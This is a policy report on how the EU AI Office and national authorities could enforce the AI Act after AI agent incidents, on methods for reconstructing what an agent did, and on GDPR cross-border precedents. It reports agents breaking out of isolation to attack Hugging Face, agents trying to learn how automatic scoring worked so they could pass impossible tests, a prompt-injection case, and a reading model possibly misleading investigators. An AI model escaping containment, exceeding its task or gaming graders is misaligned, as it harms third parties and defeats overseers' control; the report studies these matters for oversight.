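The AI Office received its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which sets the rules for formal cases, entered into force on 10 August. It covers how a developer must give technical access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine. The procedural rules that were still in draft in November concern the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, so they need not delay a case about models.

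The Commission's first formal step was to send requests for information in August to selected developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. It did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Separately, the Commission wrote to providers that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Agence Europe counted more than 30 recipients, which probably includes both groups.

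In September the Commission mostly commented. Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to set out a company's planned measures precisely. Soon afterwards the heads of several AI companies backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, thought information requests alone were not enough to enforce the Act.

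On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. According to the European Commission, the agenda included incidents in which developers lost control of models. Bot Mutiny, citing a Euronews article, reports that the experts told Virkkunen that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the requests asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

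*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), published on 14 October, revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the October requests. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. The Commission can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, but it can do little about gaps in documents that a company chose to send. The published topics of the October requests are nearly the same as those of August, so the October requests may have extended the same questionnaire. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had hit organisations based in the EU.

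Three months after the Hugging Face breach, the AI Office was still asking whether there were any European victims. The answer determines which national authorities have an interest in the case and, under the Commission's theory, may also determine whether the Act applies.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. If it opens the cases, they will be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and each could end in a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's statement. The incidents had unfolded much faster, although four months is not slow for a case of this size.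 The AI Office had advantages that no national authority would have in an ordinary agent case. The companies had identified themselves, both had offered documents, and newspapers were following the case closely.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The Commission's case could fail at the outset because the Act may not cover an agent that escapes during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, has a matching exception for models used in "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. The developer of an agent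 that breaks out of a test was trying to contain it and had not supplied it to a customer.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus among lawyers. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on the ideas of placing on the market and putting into service, which leaves the status of unreleased models uncertain. He drew a comparison with the EU's product liability rules, which let manufacturers argue in their defence that they never meant to release the product. A court that accepted the same argument under the Act would still have to decide whether a developer need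 only say that it did not want the escape or must show what it did to prevent it.

The Commission has given two answers that do not fit together very well. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the large pre-training run until the developer retires the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. On this view, the duty to run a cyberattack test in a secure sandbox applies before the test begins, and the AI Office could ask about the sandbox even if nothing had escaped from it.

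A Commission official took a narrower view, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. On this view, the AI Office can act only after harm has reached the EU. Bloomberg's sources described an intermediate position, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

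The lifecycle argument is the better one for models already on sale. The research exemption covers work on a model before its release, so it does not cover a company's tests of a released model. OpenAI's agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had apparently released by then, and Anthropic's list includes two named Claude models besides the unreleased one. OpenAI could reply that the tested version was not the one on the market, because it had switched off the filters for the test. This reply looks weak, because the filters are separate from the model and the systemic-risk duties apply to the model itself.

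The critics have the stronger reading of the Act when no customer has ever used the model. OpenAI says that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. If the company had planned to sell it, the Commission could argue that the lifecycle of a future product had already begun, but if it was purely a research tool, there may never have been a product in the legal sense. The Commission might cite the last sentence of Article 2(8), which keeps testing in real-world conditions inside the Act. That sentence was written for companies that deliberately test a system on the public, for instance in a hospital pilot, so it doesn't fit an escape well. The preamble helps the Commission a little more, because it suggests that a company's purely internal use of its own model is exempt only as long as the use does not affect people's rights.

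The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it gained the power to fine model developers. The wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents all took place before then, although the developers' duties already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case over later conduct, such as a company failing to report an incident it learned about in September or giving incomplete answers in the autumn.

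Even if the Commission won on all these points, it would still have a problem with remedies. The AI Office's strongest measure is to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and withdrawal has no effect on a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the fault, or has shut down one model and is using another. He wants regulators to specify what they can require, for example that a developer disconnect its test environments from the internet until it has solved the problem. That order would be sensible, but it would restrict the activity that Article 2(8) seems to protect.

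Developers test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards before release, to find out what the models can do. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between the models that companies use internally and the ones they sell to grow. If the Act applies only from the point of sale, as the critics read it, it would have the odd result of covering the version with the filters on but not the one that attacked Hugging Face. Scannell suggests that legislators may not have thought of this, in which case the remedy is an amendment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the legal powers already exist but that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He also wants clearer rules, which suggests some doubt about the powers.

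### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, so nobody has had to decide whether it was obliged to. The answer still matters for the RubyGems incident and for any later incident that a company would rather not report.

Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, thinks the breach was reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires one of four harms, could support this view. Nobody died, and no power grid failed. But agents ran code on a company's production machines and copied its private files, and the cost of investigating and cleaning up 41 machines might count as serious harm to property. If the files contained personal data, the breach might also have infringed EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Both arguments depend on facts that outsiders did not have in July.

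The objections are serious. Copying a file may not harm property in the sense the legislators had in mind. The duty to report falls on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the argument about unreleased models also applies here. If the research model that did most of the damage was not yet a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. It would then have to explain why the role of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same attack did not trigger the duty.

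The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits this case better than the Act does because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, and Hugging Face plainly suffered one. The code is voluntary and cannot expand a company's legal duties, but a company that signs it and then ignores it loses the easiest way to show that it complies with the law.

The wiki incident fits neither text. Hennis could not place it within any of the four harms, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes the same point about the categories in the code. Hennis also points to near misses, a term that appears in three measures of the code but not in the Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, decide whether their safety framework needs a new assessment, and update their model reports. Under the code,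 a company like OpenAI is therefore expected to track events such as the wiki incident internally, but it is not required to tell anyone about them.

The code also lists methods that signatories may use to watch their models after release, including monitoring software repositories and public forums. Hennis notes that this would have caught the wiki. It might also have caught RubyGems, which is a software repository. Each company chooses its methods, and it is not public whether OpenAI was using this one in the spring.

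American law would probably not have required a report either. Arnold and Llerena examined the three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, that require AI developers to report critical safety incidents. All three define these incidents using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

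Arnold and Llerena find each part of that test debatable in the Hugging Face incident. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every available means to solve the task. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so it was probably not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. A materially higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest part to show, since the financial damage was limited and no one was hurt. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like the one involving the wiki either.

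Their main complaint about the American laws also applies to the EU. A company has to know how serious an incident is before it knows whether to report it, but the purpose of a report is to help others find that out. In July, OpenAI may not have known that over 100 other organisations were possibly affected. Arnold and Llerena would tie the duty to how much an event reveals about a model's risks, and would include control failures that did no damage. In return, they would accept short and even anonymous reports. For agents, this is clearly better than counting harms, because in the first days it is much easier to establish that an agent escaped than to value what it took. It would also produce many more reports for the AI Office's two enforcement teams of 72 people to read.

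Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly and reports only its gravest cases. That fits the RubyGems episode, although Euractiv is cautious about whether the law required a report there, while Soares says the Act did. Nobody can be sure until the Commission or a court rules on it. On 16 September OpenAI published several more cases and its own framework for reporting misalignment, whose threshold it can change.

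### Counting from cases that companies chose to disclose

According to Faisal, Virkkunen has spoken of more than 20 documented loss-of-control incidents at leading AI companies in 2026. The order of events suggests that such incidents seemed to become more common over the summer partly because companies had started looking for them. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, OpenAI recognised its own models, and two days later Anthropic stopped its tests and began searching old records. Meta's case became public in August and Google's in September. At least some of these incidents had happened before anyone looked for them, so the disclosure dates do not reliably show when incidents occurred.

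Only Anthropic has published the number of runs its incidents came from. It reported three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A regulator can learn little from this rate about agents in commercial use, because the models in those runs were assigned to attack computer systems and reached the internet through someone's mistake. The invoice agent has no reason to attack anyone, but it is connected to a mailbox and a bank account all day, and its mistakes would look like ordinary business errors.

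The known cases are also heavily skewed towards large AI developers, which keep detailed records of their tests, employ people who can interpret them, and face scrutiny from journalists and safety researchers. A furniture maker whose agent pays the wrong supplier has no such records, staff or scrutiny, and has good reason to settle the matter quietly. The Kiro and OpenClaw incidents became known partly because Amazon's outages affect many customers and because software volunteers write in public. The Scientific Panel worried that many incidents at the leading laboratories go unreported, and the unreported share is probably higher among ordinary users of agents.

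A few cases are enough to show that something can happen, and RubyGems is the most useful of them. Its maintainers were skilled, noticed the attack immediately and had every reason to find the culprit, yet identifying the culprit still took four months and a team of outside researchers. A national authority with two or three people working on AI should not expect to do better without the developer's help.

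The published cases provide almost no evidence of how such an authority would perform, because none of the well-documented ones was clearly its responsibility. A fair test would be a case in which an agent from a small European software firm harms people in several countries while a customer is using it for ordinary work. Either no such case has happened or nobody has recognised one.

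## Technical studies: can an outsider establish what an agent did

If an unpaid supplier does realise that an agent sent its money elsewhere, and the Dutch authority obtains the invoice agent's action log, inspectors still have to work out why the agent did it. Researchers study the same problem, mostly to help developers repair their own agents, and their results suggest how well an outsider could solve it.

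### Reading the log

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. An agent's chain can begin in its design, for example in the training data or the provider's standing instructions. It can begin in the circumstances of the job, such as a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Or the model may simply have overlooked something. To tell these apart, an investigator has to reconstruct:

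- the instructions, both the provider's standing ones and the customer's request
- the exact version of the model and of the software around it
- the tools the agent could use, and its permissions in each
- the sequence of actions, with times and results
- whatever the agent read along the way, such as e-mails and web pages

The material the agent read is probably the easiest part of the record to lose, because it is bulky and often private. This invented log from the invoice agent is missing only one piece of that material.

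| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Pay €18,400 to an Irish hinge supplier, account ending 4471 | Rejected, account closed |
| 02:14:09 | Search the mailbox for the supplier's bank details | Three messages found |
| 02:14:12 | Open the newest message | Text not stored |
| 02:14:16 | Change the supplier's account to one ending 9023 | Saved |
| 02:14:19 | Pay €18,400 to the account ending 9023 | Accepted |

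The account ending 9023 belongs to a stranger, and the log fits four explanations. The message may have been an ordinary forgery announcing new bank details, in which case the agent did what a careless clerk might have done, and the software firm should have built in a check. It may have contained hidden text addressed to the agent (an attack known as prompt injection), which would call into question the firm's filters and the model's resistance to such attacks. It may have been genuine, with the correct number in it, and the agent may have taken the wrong number from somewhere else. Or a thief may have written from the supplier's real mailbox, in which case the supplier's own security failed. An inspector may still find the message in the furniture maker's mailbox, but if the agent had read a web page instead, the page could have changed by the next morning.

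In a real case from 2025, security researchers found that an e-mail with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices omit what the model received and how it reasoned. Ezell and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. They want developers to keep the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action, so investigators should treat it with some caution.

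Copies of the missing text may exist elsewhere, but only for a short time. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for approved customers. The American developer may no longer have a copy of the message by the time the hinge supplier sends its first payment reminder.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much such gaps matter. They examined 184 failed runs in Who&When, an older test collection that logs the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably determine the cause. They then recorded 220 failed runs of three agent systems in full, had experts mark the decisive step in each, and asked AI models to find it. Given only the agents' outputs, their standard method found the right step 17% of the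 time. Adding the inputs and a description of the system raised this to 30%. The method's accuracy in naming the responsible component, such as the planner or the web search tool, rose from 54% to 66%.

Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The models found the failing step in 43–52% of short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25–39% of long ones, which average 29. The percentages imply that the sample had only 28 long runs, so the second range is rough. The logs also lacked the agents' inputs, and the models would presumably score higher on complete logs. An inspector could use such a model to decide where to look first, but could not use its findings as evidence for a fine.

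People are more reliable, though they also disagree. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren reports that experts needed more than 30 hours to mark the failures in Who&When and were unsure about 15–30% of them. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian AI institute Mila who also works for Microsoft, concludes that providers cannot reasonably diagnose such failures alone if attribution is this hard with full access to logs. But the experts did not have full logs, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the conclusion is too strong. If 30 hours was the total, each run took about ten minutes, which even a small authority could manage.

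The experts also had to decide what counts as the cause. Chen and colleagues mark the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they blame that component. In the invoice agent's case, this rule would shift the blame from the model that chose the account to the bookkeeper, if one approved the change. The rule is sensible for repairing software, but a court might divide the responsibility differently.

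### Running the agent again

Rerunning an agent may not reproduce what it did the first time, for three reasons set out in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The model normally picks each word at random from the more likely candidates. The probabilities can also shift slightly depending on which other requests the provider's computers are handling. Finally, the mailbox, the bank and the web may return something different the next time. Developers can suppress the first kind of variation by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, but the other two remain.

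*ReFold* (2026), a study of how agents cope with long jobs, compares seven set-ups, each run twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature zero. In six of them, the number of solved tasks changed by only one to three between runs, but the set of tasks solved changed more. In one set-up, the total fell from 38 to 35 because the agent failed five tasks it had solved before and solved two it had failed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 runs, also found that temperature zero did not remove the variation. One model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across identical repeats. Developers can average over such differences, but this doesn't help an investigator who wants to know what an agent did in a particular run.

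Repetition is still useful for estimating how often an agent makes a mistake. Suppose the invoice agent falls for a forged change of account once in 100 attempts. An inspector who runs the same test 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing the mistake (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). About 300 attempts bring that chance below 5%. A few hundred runs of a cheap agent cost little, and a measured failure rate would be good evidence of a defect, though it cannot establish what happened that night.

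The inspector also has to reproduce the conditions of the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can reach the same decision through different steps, and that a rerun on changed data tests something different from the original run. One solution is to replace the live tools with simulated ones. The test bed in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) has ten, including e-mail and a calendar, which always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs comes from the model.

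*NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes rerunning a live model from reconstructing a past run from stored records. If the model's answers were stored along with its inputs, a computer can replay the run identically each time. The company has to set up this storage before the incident, and is unlikely to do so unless required to. Chen and colleagues found that being able to rerun the system added little once the record was complete, raising the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 33%. An authority that can ask for either the full record or the ability to rerun the system, but not both, should therefore ask for the record.

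Public bodies already test agents under controlled conditions, but few of them are market surveillance authorities. In July 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, published its third joint exercise. One strand tested agents for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud, and the other tested cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran the agent tests in the cybersecurity strand. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the Commission and eight countries as participants. France was the only EU member state among them.

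The aim was to develop common testing methods, which national authorities could also use. The most useful model for them may be a later exercise by South Korea and Singapore. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the two countries' institutes tested whether agents could finish routine multi-step jobs without leaking sensitive data. An authority could run such a test on a popular customer service agent before anyone complains, but like any test of general behaviour, it would not show why an agent made a particular payment.

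### Finding the agent's owner

When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, it could not yet name the model behind it (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discovered suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had the traces and OpenAI had the records that explained them, but nothing in the traffic connected the two.

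Researchers have proposed identifiers for this purpose, for example in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which an agent carries expiring, non-transferable credentials that establish whom it acts for and what it may do. Under such a scheme, the bank would have received the €18,400 order with proof that the furniture maker's invoice agent had sent it, and perhaps that the agent's authority did not cover new accounts. The bank could then have refused the order.

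*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents from public information up to the end of 2025. Only seven published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where they came from.

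Standards for identifying agents are still at an early stage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the US standards body NIST has begun work on agent identity, while companies increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the full chain when a person delegates to an agent that then delegates further. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

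Even a good identification scheme would mostly identify agents whose owners want them identified. Criminals would leave the credentials out, and an agent that breaks in with a stolen password appears under the name of the password's owner. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes a more modest measure that would help, which is to record the access tokens an agent's tools used. A token at least leads an investigator to an account, which somebody usually pays for.

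The Index also suggests what an authority could learn before demanding information. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 contain no public information, and for 23 of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues found nothing about outside testing. Ten agents give users a detailed record of their actions. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reaches a limit. The furniture maker may therefore have no log to hand over, in which case the authority would have to get everything from the software firm. Companies may well keep more information than they publish, but they do not readily volunteer it. Staufer and colleagues gave them four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

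### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an agent incident so far is probably METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face incident. They took no fee.

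OpenAI invited the investigators for two days at the end of July and gave them about 285 transcripts, each the complete record of one agent's run. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice. By mid-August they had spent six days on site, interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI also gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

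METR concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had test tasks that were impossible to solve because of mistakes in the test. METR thinks their main aim was to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could pass anyway, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts said. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. The unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. This confirms that a model already on sale took part, which matters to the legal dispute over unreleased models.

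The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and the full extent of the damage. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that the deletions did not affect its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks.

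The material also had gaps. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They believe they had records of a little over 90% of the activity of the agents that used the main message channel. They never found out why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed a large amount of data for an early chart and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose. But without AI, they could not have covered the material in the time they had.

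METR had earlier set out what an independent investigation needs, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews, and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts.

| Task | What the researchers used | What a national authority could bring |
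|---|---|---|
| Find the step at which a run failed | Complete logs and several expert readers (Chen and colleagues) | A few good log readers and the power to demand logs, if the company kept them |
| Estimate how often an agent errs | 60,000 runs under fixed settings (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) | A few hundred runs through a customer account, perhaps on a newer version |
| Establish what companies disclose | Seven expert annotators and public documents (Staufer and colleagues) | The same documents, plus orders for unpublished ones |
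| Reconstruct a large incident | Three specialists, the developer's cooperation and $400,000 of computing (METR) | Legal powers over the seller and user of the agent, and a request to the AI Office about the model |

The computing alone was worth about as much as the Bundesnetzagentur's three specialist posts cost in a year. No national authority is likely to spend that on one case, but few cases would need it. The log of one run of the invoice agent might fill a few pages. If the log was complete, an experienced software engineer could probably explain the payment within a day or two.

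An authority would also have powers that METR lacked, since an inspector can choose the questions and the dates and order the software firm to produce its records. METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill and acknowledges that, while drafting, it was conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. The model would be harder for an authority to examine. The AI Office can evaluate a model under its own powers, but if the developer has already withdrawn the version involved, the inspectors in The Hague would have only the records of what it did.

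### Agents from different companies

Now suppose the hinge supplier uses a debt collection agent from another software firm, and that agent and the buyer's agent agree on a new account number by e-mail. An outsider could find the message in the buyer's log but would need the supplier's log to learn why its agent sent it.

Nugteren argues that no duty in the Act fully covers such cases. A provider must analyse how its high-risk system interacts with others, but nobody has to combine the findings of several providers, so no authority receives the whole account. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address this gap by treating linked components that together influence a high-risk decision as one system, but they don't help when separate companies control the agents and no single high-risk purpose connects them.

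One of Nugteren's examples is an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined and in under 3% when used separately. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerned attackers who combine models on purpose, and both models are long out of date.

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a better example. A single sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no program had malfunctioned. Two US regulators published a joint account the same year. They could do this because exchanges keep time-stamped records of every order and the regulators had authority over the exchanges. Business agents that negotiate by e-mail do not go through an exchange, so regulators would not have this central source of records.

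Nugteren proposes verifiable identifiers for agents, standard records of their interactions, and investigation procedures that the AI Office would develop with several providers and test in pilots. *Visibility into AI Agents* had already suggested that tool providers, as well as deployers, keep logs so that investigators can compare the two sets. That would probably be the quickest improvement for the invoice case, because the bank and the e-mail host already record what passes through their systems. They would only need to note which requests came from an agent and be willing to share their records with an authority that cannot compel them to.

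### Punishing the missing record

An authority may not need to reconstruct what an agent did. A food inspector can close a kitchen over a broken refrigerator without proving that anybody fell ill. Similarly, an AI authority could penalise a software firm for keeping no logs, never testing its agent against forged e-mails, or letting the agent pay new accounts unchecked.

Nannini and colleagues regard untraceable drift in a high-risk agent as a breach in itself. They advise providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inspector could ask for that inventory on the first day and would need no knowledge of machine learning to notice that a provider does not have one.

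This kind of enforcement suits authorities with two or three people working on AI. It also avoids rewarding poor record-keeping. If an authority always had to prove what the agent did, the company that kept the fewest records would be the safest from enforcement.

The approach works only where the law requires the records and safeguards, and the Act's logging and testing duties do not cover the invoice agent. What a sufficient log contains is also unsettled. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and had aimed to finish the delayed drafts by the end of 2026. If the standard accepts logs of an agent's outputs alone, a company could comply fully and still leave a fifth of the agent's failures unexplained, as in Who&When. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Act treats oversight mainly as human attention rather than automated logging and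 detection of unusual behaviour. An authority might therefore struggle to penalise a provider for lacking the technical safeguards that agents need most.

Whether an authority needs to establish the cause depends on the harm. In the invoice case, requiring someone to telephone the supplier before the agent used a new account would have stopped the payment under all four explanations of the log, so the authority could order that safeguard without finding the missing e-mail. In the French hospital case, the rejected applicant wants to know why the hiring agent ranked her so low, and no general safeguard would give her the reason. If the hospital kept no log, the authority can fine it once the duty to keep one applies, but she will still not learn whether the agent marked her down for her name.

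## What GDPR enforcement showed about cross-border cases

The rejected applicant can also turn to an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which covers her file whether or not the hiring agent counts as high-risk. It has applied since May 2018 and sets out in detail how national authorities must work together when a company operates in several countries. No AI authority has a comparable record yet, so data protection authorities' experience is the best available guide to how national regulators handle cross-border cases.

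### From complaint to binding decision

The one-stop-shop applies when a company handles personal data through offices in several member states, or through one office in a way that substantially affects people in several. Article 56 makes the data protection authority in the country of the company's main establishment the lead authority. The main establishment is the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about data. A company's choice of European headquarters therefore largely determines its lead regulator. Other authorities keep local cases, such as a complaint that affects people in only one country.

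People can still complain to their home authority, which passes cross-border complaints to the lead authority. The lead investigates and, under Article 60, sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", and if none of them does, they are all bound by the draft. If the lead accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two more weeks to object. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which every national authority has a seat.

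Under Article 65, the Board settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority within one month, or two in complex cases. If it fails to reach that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision consistent with the Board's.

Article 66 lets an authority that sees an urgent need impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. It can also ask the Board for a binding decision, which is due within two weeks. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this route against Meta in 2023. In July its authority temporarily banned the company from using people's behaviour to target advertisements without their consent. In late October the Board told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. The process took more than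 three months, which is about as fast as the system has moved against a large company.

### How eight objections raised a fine

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data and what it shared with other Facebook companies. According to its *Summary of Decision* (2022), the DPC sent its draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020, and eight of them objected. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that several rejected the proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million.

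The DPC could not agree with the objectors and referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021, which decided it on 28 July. The EDPB (2021) asked Ireland to amend its findings on transparency and to change how it calculated a fine for several infringements at once. It also required the DPC to take account of the turnover of WhatsApp's parent company, which was far larger than WhatsApp's own. In August the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* also reprimanded the company and ordered it to correct its practices. WhatsApp challenged both the fine and the Board's decision in court.

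The case took about 32 months. The Irish investigation took 24 of them, the talks between authorities almost six, and the Board's decision and the final drafting less than three. Disagreement between regulators took much less time than the investigation, though it is often blamed for slow enforcement. It also led to a fine that might be large enough to matter to a company of Facebook's size.

An inquiry into an agent could not take two years to reach a draft decision, because a deployer may lawfully delete the agent's log after six months, or sooner if the agent is not high-risk. In the WhatsApp inquiry, the company's privacy notices and internal policies were still available in 2020.

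### The figures for 2025

According to the EDPB's latest figures, authorities added 414 cross-border cases to its register in 2025 and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, of which 572 led to final decisions. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq calls this a notable increase. The figures show that authorities do cooperate, and most of these cases never make the news.

National authorities issued €1.15 billion in fines that year. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) attributes €530.8 million of this to Ireland, almost all of it from one decision about TikTok's data transfers. A single case can therefore make a year's enforcement look strict. Between 2018 and 2023, only 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine, partly because many complaints are trivial and others end when the company hands over the requested data.

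Portugal's data protection authority is an example of a regulator with too little capacity. In 2025 it opened 3,201 cases, carried out 244 inspections, began 88 proceedings that could lead to a fine, and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. It blames its procedure, in which companies submit paper originals that staff then scan and send back. In September 2025 it asked parliament for a new law.

When the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states for a 2024 study, many said that shortages of people and money forced them to put complaints ahead of their own investigations. The European Commission's review of the GDPR the same year found that staff numbers had grown in most countries, but that authorities still considered them too low. These authorities had existed for years before the GDPR and covered only one subject, so an AI authority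 whose staff also regulate telecoms or medicines is unlikely to be better off.

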